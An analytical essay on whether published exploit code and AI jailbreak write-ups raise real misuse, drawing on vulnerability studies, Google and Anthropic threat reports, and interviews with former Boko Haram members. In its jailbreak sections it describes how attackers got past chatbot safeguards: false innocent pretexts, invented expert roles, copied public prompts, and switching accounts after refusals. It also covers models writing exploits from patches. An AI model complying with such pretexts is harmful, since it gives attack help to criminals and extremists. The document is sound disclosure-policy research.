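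Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and attackers had exploited 3.7%. Both were true of 1.3%. These shares imply that attackers exploited about one in five flaws with public code, compared with about one in 40 without it. They also imply that about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

Among the exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as the others, and attacks on them reached six times as many organisations. This comparison leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it measures how heavily attackers used a flaw, not whether they used it. Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good, says report* obscured this distinction by comparing flaws that had both public code and recorded attacks with the other 98.7% of flaws, most of which had never been attacked.

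Cyentia also found that exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier for flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch than for flaws whose code came out afterwards. The figure in the previous volume of the series was 47 days. Cyentia advised readers not to dwell on the exact number, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening and a longer study will produce a larger average.

Cyentia measured the 98-day shift from the date of the patch, so a late patch makes attacks look early, and more data would not fix this. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, researchers publish code for both on day 50, and attacks on both begin on day 100. One maker releases its patch on day 10 and the other on day 100. Counting from the patch, attacks on the first flaw began after 90 days and attacks on the second began immediately. Only the second flaw had code published before its patch,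 so early code appears to have sped up the attacks by 90 days, even though both attacks started on the same date.

The users of the second product were worse off because its maker was slow to release a patch, and they had none when the attacks began. The published code made no difference in this example. Slow patching could also explain some of the 98-day shift.

### Why public code and attacks can rise together

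Cyentia wrote that it had "ruled out all other hypotheses" that might explain the earlier attacks. It had tested whether early code helps defenders patch or detect attacks sooner and whether it helps attackers, but not whether researchers and attackers choose the same flaws.

Criminals and researchers have good reason to choose the same flaws. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular email server is valuable to a criminal, and demonstrating it will bring a researcher recognition. Neither is interested in a flaw that crashes an obscure program. Flaws with public exploit code would therefore be attacked more heavily even if no attacker ever read the code.

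Researchers' choice of flaws fits this explanation. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, Robin The (2026) found that public proofs of concept disproportionately target severe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network.

Sometimes the attack comes first and leads to the publication. A security firm may notice an unfamiliar attack, work out which flaw it uses and publish a demonstration. If a dataset records only whether a flaw has public exploit code and whether attackers used the flaw, this case will add to the correlation between publication and attack.

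Detection can also inflate the figures. Security devices detect many attacks by their signatures, which are patterns that identify a known exploit. If public code makes signatures easier to write, attacks on flaws with public code will be easier to detect. Some of the recorded activity may also come from testers running the public code, since sensor data doesn't always distinguish a hired tester from a criminal.

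Attackers can exploit some simple flaws without any code, which could distort the comparison, so Cyentia repeated the analysis using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine. The gap in activity grew from 15-fold to nearly 30-fold. This makes it harder to explain the gap by the type of flaw, but two flaws of the same type can still differ greatly in how many people run the affected software.

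I doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Copying code takes less work than writing it, and the worms of 2001 show that attackers do copy. But we can't infer from the 15-fold figure how much activity would disappear if researchers stopped publishing.

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) compared several databases with attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. A listing in Exploit-DB, a public archive of proofs of concept, did not reliably indicate that attackers were using a flaw. Flaws in the exploit kits that criminals sell to one another were more likely to be attacked. This may be because kits are easier to use than proofs of concept, but criminals also fill their kits with flaws they expect to be profitable.

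### Before and after publication

Following the same flaw over time reduces the selection problem. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) did this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using 14 honeypots, computers that have no legitimate users and are set up to attract attacks. They tracked 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and recorded attacks on only 44.

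The researchers estimated that publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks a day, based on how attacks on each flaw changed after publication, with flaws that were still secret as a control group. A regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws found a smaller increase, of about 0.11. In the raw averages, secret flaws attracted 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch 0.45, and patched flaws 0.07. Those averages would suggest that publication protects people, but they compare different flaws of very different ages.

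The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. The evidence on patches is less consistent. Under one method, patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while under another, patched flaws had slightly more attacks. Both results could be partly right, because a patch protects the people who install it but also shows attackers what was wrong. When a flaw was announced with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

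*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed through a more limited process, which gives the maker time to prepare a patch. According to Siddharth Bhattacharya's seminar summary, the attack data came from intrusion alerts at a security provider's clients in 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target organisations, but it did not change the total number of attacks.

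An attack that comes sooner can still do more damage, because fewer people have installed the patch by then. So the finding supports delaying publication even though it doesn't show that publication increases the total number of attacks. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once, possibly because attackers take advantage of defenders being busy.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitraş that found a much larger effect. The study identified 18 flaws that attackers had used secretly for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. They rose from very low levels, perhaps because attackers use a secret flaw sparingly to avoid exposing it. Even so, the increase is hard to attribute to selection, because the study compared attacks using the same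 flaws before and after disclosure.

### Separating the code from the description

These before-and-after studies mostly measure what happens when a flaw becomes public in any form. A written advisory, a patch and a working exploit may all appear in the same week, and any of them could help an attacker.

Arora and colleagues included a variable for available exploits and found that it had no significant effect. But they counted written explanations of how to exploit a flaw as exploits, even without code, and their estimate effectively rested on a single flaw. The result doesn't show that code is harmless, or that it is no more harmful than a description alone.

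Exploit code usually follows an advisory so quickly that it is hard to tell which one led to attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study led by Householder that found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 listed flaws. Half of that code appeared within two days, but the average was 91 days because some exploits took much longer. These late exploits would be the most useful to study, because if attacks on a flaw jumped when code appeared months after a detailed advisory, the advisory would be an unlikely cause.

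Researchers could run a similar test on Metasploit, a popular free toolkit of packaged exploits that testers can run with little preparation. They could compare attacks on a flaw shortly before and after its exploit joins the toolkit. Cyentia suggests that published code makes attacks easier partly through hacking tools, both legitimate and malicious, but its comparison does not measure the effect of these tools separately.

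*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses a natural experiment in which disclosures rose for a reason other than a sudden interest among attackers. In March 2026, the large firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing began to disclose many more flaws because they had early access to a new AI model that could find them.

Mosk recorded public exploit code separately from real attacks. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds at the Glasswing firms relative to 26 other large firms outside China, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months did not detectably change. A widely used scoring system gave the extra flaws about the same chance of exploitation as earlier ones, so they were not obviously harmless.

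Attackers may have limited time and pick only the most profitable flaws, so doubling the amount of public exploit code need not double the number of flaws they use. But such attacks are rare, so Mosk's data can rule out only a large increase, such as a doubling. The study also counts exploited flaws, not attacks on each, so public code could still attract many more attackers to the flaws they choose, as the Cyentia figures suggest.

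### How much public code works

Most listed flaws have no public exploit. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) matched 470,921 reports from 13 websites against nearly 235,000 listed flaws and found no proof of concept for 78.9% of the flaws. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because fewer than one in five reports gave the CVE number needed for matching.

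This leaves 21.1% of flaws with a proof of concept in Dang and colleagues' study, compared with 6.5% in the Cyentia study and about 4% in Householder's. The three studies cover different years and sources, and Dang and colleagues also count reports that contain no program. Almost a third of their reports instead give a web address, some input to type or a series of steps, so a complete description of these flaws is enough to carry out an attack.

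Many flaws can't be reproduced from a published report alone. Dang and colleagues had eight people try to reproduce 150 flaws by following the reports, and the participants reproduced only 42 directly. The reports typically left out about 30% of the important details, such as how to set up the affected software. When the participants combined several reports and used a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors, they reproduced 118. Incomplete reports therefore slow readers down but may not stop determined ones.

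The number of copies online is a poor measure of how many exploits exist. The Leiden thesis counted more than 93,000 GitHub repositories that referred to 6,531 flaws, about 14 per flaw. Most were copies of other people's repositories, and a small group of users had written much of the original material. Persuading a few prolific authors to delay publication could therefore have a large effect, while deleting one repository may achieve little.

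Much of what people publish as exploit code is not exploit code. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits, reviews new GitHub repositories before adding them to its database. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck has accepted only about 45% this year, down from about 51%. The most common reason for rejection is that a repository contains no exploit, followed by fake AI-generated code. A few repositories contain malicious code that targets the person who runs it. In one case, somebody took VulnCheck's own scanner, added a hidden command that downloads and runs malware, and re-uploaded it.

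Criminals also exploit flaws without public code. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers were already exploiting 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware when those flaws were first identified. About a third of the 2025 ransomware-linked flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Withholding a proof of concept would not have prevented the attacks that had already used this third of the flaws.

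### How quickly attacks follow

People who argue against publishing exploit code often cite figures for the time from publication to attack. Most of these figures measure how soon attacks follow a flaw's short written entry in the CVE list, whether or not any exploit code is public.

Garrity (2026), in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also shows that the times vary widely.

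| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In roughly a quarter of cases, the first attack came before or at the same time as the CVE entry, so the entry is unlikely to have caused it. Another 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. A patch had probably been available for most of that time, although some products never get one.

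The median may have fallen because attackers had more new flaws to choose from and used more recent ones, rather than because they are working faster. The number of listed flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

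Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a sharper change among serious flaws. It counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The two companies use different sources and count different flaws, so both could be right.

Other estimates differ even more. Charrier and Weiner, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, found an average of five days for flaws disclosed and exploited in 2023. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own data give a median of 298 days for flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure. Much of this difference arises because 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates they examined were the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, which can be years after the first attack.

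They also found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. This error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. A study using those dates would have made attacks seem to follow publication almost instantly. They noticed the mistake only because their system keeps the source of every date.

The most alarming figures are measured from the release of exploit code. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite earlier reports that weaponisation took an average of one hour and seven minutes after publication, and that attacks began as little as 22 minutes after disclosure. They did not measure these times themselves, and 22 minutes is an extreme case, but it shows that for some flaws an administrator has no realistic chance to install a patch between the release of the code and the first attack.

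### What defenders gain from public code

People who publish exploits argue that the code helps defenders test their systems, detect attacks and persuade others to patch. Both the evidence for these benefits and some of the studies meant to refute them have gaps.

The most direct benefit of publishing exploit code is that defenders can test their systems with it, but this benefit is also the least measured, and Cyentia's data don't cover it. Work by Dang and colleagues suggests that it is smaller than one would expect from the number of published exploits, because so many fail without repair. Administrators also have to check that any exploit they download isn't malicious.

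Public code can help with detection too. Peterson describes how VulnCheck's team runs exploits against systems it has built, writes detection rules from the results and tries to get around those rules. But Cyentia found that detection signatures appeared more slowly when code came out before the patch. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* gives the median as 27 days in those cases, compared with four days when the patch came first.

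Cyentia concluded that publishing exploit code early doesn't speed up detection. A more likely explanation for the gap in detection is that researchers who wait for a patch have usually worked with the product's maker, which can warn security companies in advance. Both groups of flaws had public code and differed in the order of events, so the comparison doesn't show whether signature writers would have done better or worse without code.

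The evidence on patching has the same limitation. Cyentia found that organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when exploit code was published before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Publishing early did not make customers patch faster. But the study did not compare these flaws with similar ones that never had public code, so it can't rule out that exploit code released after a patch persuades some companies to install the patch.

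Cyentia also measured how quickly customers applied fixes, not how quickly software makers produced them, so its figures don't test Schneier's argument that full disclosure puts pressure on makers. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them wrote with other researchers, that found makers released patches sooner when a flaw became public early. They also cite a theoretical model in which neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best for society, because a deadline can push the maker to act while still giving it time. In both cases the pressure comes from disclosing the flaw, which a researcher can do without releasing an exploit.

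Publishing exploit code only after the patch is out keeps much of the code's benefit for testing. Cyentia recommends leaving more time between the two, and it praised Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for adding 30 days before it publishes full details. Many systems are still exposed after that delay. When the patch came before the exploit code, a median of 49.1% of systems had the fix after three months, and 70.6% had it after a year.

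## Do published jailbreaks lead to more misuse of AI models?

Researchers who study ordinary exploits can compare flaws that have public code with flaws that don't, although attackers and researchers tend to pick the same flaws. Jailbreaks are harder to study because most misuse of a hosted model is recorded in the developer's logs. Outsiders learn about it only when the company publishes a report or somebody interviews the people responsible.

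A published jailbreak adds to misuse only if malicious users see it, try it, get past the safeguards with it, and receive useful help they couldn't have got elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want a model's help with a crime. If 3,000 see the write-up, 600 try it and it works for 60, perhaps 30 get a useful answer, and six of those had no other source. Publication has then helped six people. If the jailbreak worked for half of the 600 instead of a tenth, the total would be 30. Whether even six is tolerable depends on what they wanted, because six more phishing campaigns would hardly be noticeable, while one more biological attack could be a catastrophe.

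### Copied prompts

The clearest evidence that attackers read published jailbreaks is almost two years old. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google, 2025) examined how government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini chatbot. It found a handful of cases in which someone pasted in a publicly available jailbreak prompt and added a request, such as one for ransomware. Gemini refused, though it gave one group some simple code for converting text. That group tried a second public prompt to get the attack tool it wanted, was refused again and abandoned the session.

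These groups could presumably have written better prompts, but they copied public ones, probably because trying them took little effort. Most of the misuse Google saw involved no jailbreak. The hackers mainly used Gemini much as other people do, for research, translation and fixing their code.

Google's data may overrepresent failed jailbreaks, because refusals are easy to spot in the logs while successful jailbreaks can look like ordinary conversations. The data also cover only groups Google had already identified, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards held.

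### Pretexts that worked

By November 2025, some attackers were getting past Gemini's safeguards. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes hackers who gave Gemini false but innocent reasons for their requests. Gemini at first refused a hacker linked to China, but after the hacker supplied a pretext, it provided information that could help exploit a system. The hacker then reused the pretext for other tasks. An Iranian group tried similar pretexts.

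Google thought the China-linked hacker had learned from the exchange with Gemini. If so, the hacker found out what worked by using the model and didn't need a published write-up. Google did not trace where the idea first came from, so the hacker may also have read about it somewhere, but people can think of lying about their reasons without reading a research paper.

The same approach contributed to a much larger crime. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) recounts how a small group of hackers without state backing posed as professional testers to get help from Claude and ChatGPT, and stole hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The models helped them find vulnerabilities and build tools they used in the attack. The hackers knew something about cybersecurity but were relatively unskilled. The case is good evidence that a bypass can produce useful help, but it doesn't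 appear to involve a published jailbreak.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February 2026 described false scenarios still in use, but reported no state-backed group achieving a breakthrough with AI. One Chinese group consulted Gemini several days a week, but the model did not comply when the group tried to create forbidden capabilities. The May 2026 edition described hackers giving the model false expert roles, which Google classed as a way of steering models past their safeguards.

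Google also wrote in the May report that attackers had not achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the "core security logic" of frontier models. That statement comes from a discussion of attacks on AI systems and the software around them, so it is weak evidence about people who jailbreak a chatbot to get harmful answers. The same report describes attempts at such jailbreaks.

The most serious case in the May report may not have involved a jailbreak. Criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and Google had high confidence that they had found and weaponised it with an AI model, though probably not Gemini. They could have used a model without safeguards, or asked a hosted model for something that its safeguards allowed. This case would therefore count as an AI-assisted attack, but not necessarily as one that depended on a jailbreak.

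Google has since focused on automation, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for November 2026 describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous frameworks that run several AI agents. This could make a published jailbreak less important, because an attacker who splits work among agents may never send a request that looks harmful. It could also make one more important, because an attacker who needs a jailbreak can build it into the software once and reuse it thousands of times.

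### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state hackers, criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards. It also says it chose these cases because they were notable and novel rather than typical, so the report can't show what share of misuse depends on jailbreaks, let alone on published ones.

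Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic analysis with a larger sample of 832 accounts, which the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The figure does not show how they got the model to help.

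In the September report, none of Anthropic's cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Two claims of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had been widely publicised in June. If such publicity quickly led to serious misuse, Fable 5 would be an obvious place to find it.

The absence is still only weak reassurance. Fable 5 was off the market for more than two weeks, and the public claims included answers or a rough account of the method rather than complete instructions. Attackers may also have preferred Anthropic's other models because those models had narrower safety margins, and so had no need to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

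### How methods circulate

Public research is only one way a jailbreak can reach a malicious user. Neves, who leads a threat-intelligence team at Moonshot, a group that monitors online extremism, found members of the "sovereign citizen" movement sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations on X and Telegram, and working out together how to get the answers they wanted. Much of this concerned pseudo-legal arguments, so it is stronger evidence that extremists share prompts than that they get dangerous help.

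Other exchanges that Neves describes are plainly harmful. Users of the forum 4chan shared guides and tools for bypassing safeguards to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Supporters of Islamic State asked each other for advice about "dark" language models, which are built or altered for illicit use. Neves nonetheless considers extremists well behind cybercriminals, who often trade jailbreaking methods and tools in their own communities.

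Neves also cites the security firm Flashpoint, which recorded a 1,500% rise in discussions of malicious AI use between November and December 2025. A rise that steep is hard to interpret without knowing how many discussions there were in November. The figure also measures discussion rather than misuse, and some of the people involved may never try to misuse a model.

Published jailbreaks may also lead to misuse through people who sell AI tools to criminals. In 2025, Google found a maturing underground market in such tools, with subscription tiers much like those of legitimate software. Customers don't have to read about jailbreaks, because the seller maintains the bypass for them, as the group that Microsoft sued allegedly did. A technical write-up read by only a few criminals could therefore affect many crimes, and counting its malicious readers would understate its effect.

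### What Boko Haram's members learned

The most detailed account of a violent group learning to jailbreak AI models comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. For a study published in July 2026, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from the jihadist movement's two main factions and described using six companies' chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and review past operations.

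They had learned mostly from foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, who visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get past refusals. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that a former member told Juelich the trainers used a projector to demonstrate the tools. The trainers also supplied laptops and gave follow-up help.

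The factions then set up dedicated AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the teams had between five and 20 people, who questioned the models and passed the answers to commanders. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access. When a model refused, the teams could give a false reason for asking, switch to another company's model, change accounts or ask the foreign trainers for help. Former members described refusals as manageable.

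One group in Google's 2025 report copied a prompt from a website and gave up after two refusals. An individual who does the same is much less likely to get past a model's safeguards than a team that can return the next day with a different account and a coach. Safeguard tests that use a fixed list of public jailbreaks could therefore underestimate what an organised group can do.

The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of write-ups, because it shows that a method spread inside the movement through in-person training but not where the trainers got it. They might have found it in a research paper or on a public forum, or worked it out by experimenting. Withholding papers would have made no difference if they had worked it out themselves. But if they relied on public sources to replace methods that developers had blocked, less publication might have made their courses go out of date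 sooner.

Interviews with former fighters also depend on memory, and the fighters could not always know what a better-trained colleague had typed. Press accounts disagree about when Juelich interviewed them. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives mainly 2023 and 2024. The disagreement matters less because most of the AI use the fighters described dates from 2024. AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then, and the study did not test current safeguards.

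### How much the answers help

Bypassing a safeguard does not necessarily produce useful help. Former Boko Haram members reported practical gains from AI, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks with smaller units. But as HSToday notes, Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or claim that it had enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Some of the requests were also for general information that safeguards would not normally block.

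Expert review of the answers is more exact but measures something narrower. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes tests by Alice, a company that sells AI safety services. In February 2026, its staff played a lone attacker in conversations with several leading models, without using technical jailbreaks. Specialists with doctorates in chemistry and biology rated the answers for safety, accuracy and how easily someone could act on them. Some answers failed, meaning they were both highly unsafe and practical to use.

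Klempner presents examples instead of an overall failure rate, and Alice has a commercial reason to find failures. But if ordinary persuasion is enough to get such answers, published jailbreaks add less to misuse than the alarming content of a jailbroken answer would suggest. Tests by Tech Against Terrorism, cited by ASIS International, also suggest that many requests need no special method. The models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Some of the other 43% may have been harmless on their own, so they didn't necessarily all produce dangerous answers.

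A model's answer can look more useful than it is. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes an answer that ran to thousands of words and resembled a laboratory protocol, but experts noted technical inaccuracies in it. A novice may not discover such errors until an attempt fails. Expert ratings therefore measure the quality of the text, while a test of uplift would have to compare what novices accomplish using the text with what other novices accomplish using only a search engine.

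Even a correct answer from a jailbroken model removes only one obstacle to misuse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only thing stopping people from building weapons, since they also need the will, materials and an organisation. Cyberattacks require far less, and an attacker may need little beyond a laptop and a working exploit. A successful jailbreak for hacking should therefore lead to real harm more often than one for biology, even though the worst biological outcome is far worse.

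Comparing the answer with what is available in a library can also understate the benefit to an attacker. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two ways AI could help bomb plotters, by improving their technical skill and by making them harder to detect. A plotter who can ask a model has less need to approach other people, any of whom might tell the police. A jailbreak could therefore help a plotter even if an acquaintance could have told them the same things.

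In its September report, Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, which includes attacks that were already possible but now take fewer resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises the cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones", while an Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports Anthropic's warning that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year ago. Both can be true, because an attack that used to need a team is new for someone who can now carry it out alone.

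### Models without safeguards

A malicious user who can't jailbreak a hosted model may be able to download one and remove its safeguards. If that model helps them just as much, the published jailbreak hasn't made them more capable. Developers have used this kind of comparison for years. In 2023, Google's bug-bounty rules excluded harmful answers that were available online and harmful uses that other tools made possible.

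Attackers can rely on open-weight models for simple tasks. In 2025, Google identified malware that a Russian state group had used in operations against Ukraine. The malware used an open-weight model to generate short commands for collecting documents from victims' computers. The group didn't need to jailbreak a leading commercial model, so restricting jailbreak write-ups would not have hindered it.

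Criminals' behaviour suggests that open models are a poorer substitute for commercial ones on harder tasks. The makers of one underground toolkit advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for hacking, but Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. The makers had good reason to avoid companies that could cut them off, so their use of commercial models suggests that running their own was too difficult or gave worse results.

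Klempner gives two reasons why safeguards on commercial models are still useful when open models are available. Open models lag behind the best commercial ones, especially on the most complex tasks, and switching to an open model takes effort. Klempner uses a rule of thumb that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. If 80 people start and the effort doubles three times, ten are left. If a jailbreak write-up saves them one of those doublings, 20 are left.

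The rule is too neat to take literally, but it points to a harm of publication that a comparison of answers would miss. Even when two sources contain the same information, more people may persist long enough to use it from one than from the other. A ready-made prompt should therefore matter more than an explanation of why it works, at least to people with little patience. The prompt would matter less to a group like Boko Haram, which had a team and a training programme.

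The effect of a published jailbreak also depends on what less protected models can do. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company do little for society if others don't care about safety: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." If a less protected model gives the same help, a published jailbreak of a better protected one mostly changes which model the attacker uses. A jailbreak is likely to add most to misuse when the better protected model can do something that no weakly protected model can. Such jailbreaks also score highest for capability gain on Anthropic's draft scale.

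### How long a published jailbreak lasts

A developer can block a jailbreak of a hosted model everywhere at once, whereas a software exploit keeps working on every unpatched machine. But attackers can keep using the general idea behind a jailbreak after its exact wording stops working. The attackers in Google's January 2025 report failed with copied text, possibly because Google had seen it too, although Google didn't report how old the prompts were. After Google caught attackers using false pretexts in 2025, it strengthened its classifiers and the model, but its February and May 2026 reports describe further attackers using invented roles and scenarios. Google doesn't always make clear how far they got, but they evidently thought the idea was still worth trying.

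The risk of publishing a jailbreak changes over time, which complicates a rule that permits descriptions and forbids working prompts. In the first few days, the full text is the most dangerous thing to publish because anyone can paste it into the model. A year later the text may no longer work, while a description of the general technique can still help somebody invent a variant. Other developers also need that description to build a defence against the whole class of jailbreaks, so withholding it indefinitely would do harm too.

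### What publication has improved

The strongest argument for publishing jailbreaks is that developers fix the ones the public knows about. There is good evidence that developers improve their safeguards after learning of a bypass, but less evidence that publication causes them to do so. Google and Anthropic both improved their safeguards without needing anyone to publish a working prompt. Google strengthened Gemini after watching attackers in its own logs, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 followed Amazon's private report and the government's order.

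Publicizing that a bypass exists may also help. Anthropic introduced its draft severity scale and open reporting programme after the Fable 5 dispute, which had become public without usable instructions for the bypass.

Publication probably matters more when a company ignores private reports, as some have, but no study shows whether AI companies fix published jailbreaks faster than privately reported ones. Such a study would be fairly easy if companies released the dates when they received each report and fixed the jailbreak.

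AI developers publish some details of attacks themselves. Google has published some of the prompts that attackers used, and Anthropic's September report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to WDBO. Presumably the companies concluded that other defenders would learn more from these examples than attackers would. They could choose what to leave out and had already acted against the accounts involved, which an outside researcher can't do. Still, this practice is hard to reconcile with the view that attackers' prompts should never be published.

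### A study that could measure the effect

No published study appears to compare misuse of AI models before and after a jailbreak write-up. The threat reports describe cases but not rates, and Juelich's interviews describe a group whose members learned mainly from trainers. A before-and-after count for one famous jailbreak wouldn't show that publishing it increased misuse, because use of AI is growing and misuse would probably have risen anyway.

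A better study would follow many jailbreaks of similar severity, some public and some secret. Bug bounties have accidentally created a comparison group, since their non-disclosure agreements keep valid jailbreaks secret. Researchers would have to match the two groups carefully, because the secret jailbreaks mostly concern biology, while many public ones concern hacking or are easier to find.

The study should also distinguish descriptions of jailbreaks from working prompts. Researchers could follow three comparable sets of jailbreaks and count how often people used each set, including close variants, to get seriously harmful help.

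| What became public | Harmful successes in the month before | In the month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| A general description | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| The full prompt | 40 | 110 | +70 |

In this invented example, misuse would have risen by 20 cases without any publication. The description added five cases and the full prompt added 50, so releasing the prompt instead of the description led to 45 more cases. If real data looked like this, a rule that allowed descriptions but not prompts would prevent most of the harm that publication causes. If the last two rows were about equal, the rule would prevent very little of it.

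Reliable counts of misuse would be difficult to get. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer knows what to look for and will detect more attempts, even if the actual number hasn't risen. Researchers could correct for this by running the same detector over logs from before publication, if the developer had kept them. They would also need to exclude curious users and safety testers, who probably make up most of the people who try a famous jailbreak in its first week.

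Responsible researchers publish a technique only after the developer has blocked it, so the count on that developer's model should fall whatever the write-up contains. Any harm would appear in variants of the technique and on other companies' models. Measuring it would require several developers to share their counts, perhaps through the independent clearinghouse that Gleave and Barton-Cooper have proposed.

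For jailbreaks that every affected company had fixed, a clearinghouse could go further and randomly choose which write-ups to release immediately and which to hold for two months. This would keep the results from being skewed by researchers publishing the most attractive jailbreaks first. Including jailbreaks that still worked would be unethical, so researchers would learn more about variants than about the dangerous days before a fix. The experiment would also miss people who apply a write-up's idea to an open-weight model at home, where no company keeps a log.

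## Does the distinction hold when AI can write the exploit?

A rule that permits descriptions but restricts exploits is based on the assumption that most attackers lack the skill and time to turn a description into an exploit. A criminal may now be able to give an AI model a published advisory and get working code back, which would weaken that assumption.

The argument is strongest for patches. A software maker can word an advisory vaguely, but a patch has to change the faulty code, and anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. Skilled attackers have long worked backwards from patches to exploits, and a capable model could let unskilled attackers do the same.

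### An early measurement

*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models could do with each kind of public information. The researchers chose 100 flaws in open-source web applications, listed between 2017 and 2024, and rebuilt each faulty system to check whether an attack worked. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to write a proof of concept for each flaw.

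| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the affected source files | 21% | 34% |
| The same, plus other relevant parts of the code | 38% | 54% |
| Added context, guided reasoning and feedback on failed attempts | 68% | 72% |

Given only a description, both models failed on 92 of the 100 flaws, so withholding code would still have stopped most attackers who depended on these models. But an open-source program's patch and source code are often public as soon as the description is, so an attacker can start from the third row.

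Zhao and colleagues traced 86.4% of the models' failures to missing context about how the application was laid out, such as where its files were. In 2025 the researchers had to supply much of that context. An AI agent that can search the code could now collect much of it without help.

The results probably overstate how often the same models would succeed on an arbitrary flaw. The researchers drew 175 candidates, one of each of five types in each of 35 rounds, and dropped the 75 that weren't open source or that they couldn't reproduce. If the models would have failed on all 75, the best success rate would fall from 72% to about 41%. Rebuilding the other 100 systems took more than 600 hours, about six hours for each flaw, and an attacker who wants to test code privately has to do something similar.

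Some of the flaws had also been public for years, so the models may have seen exploits for them in training. That can't easily explain all the successes, because two public databases accepted 23 of the generated proofs of concept as new entries.

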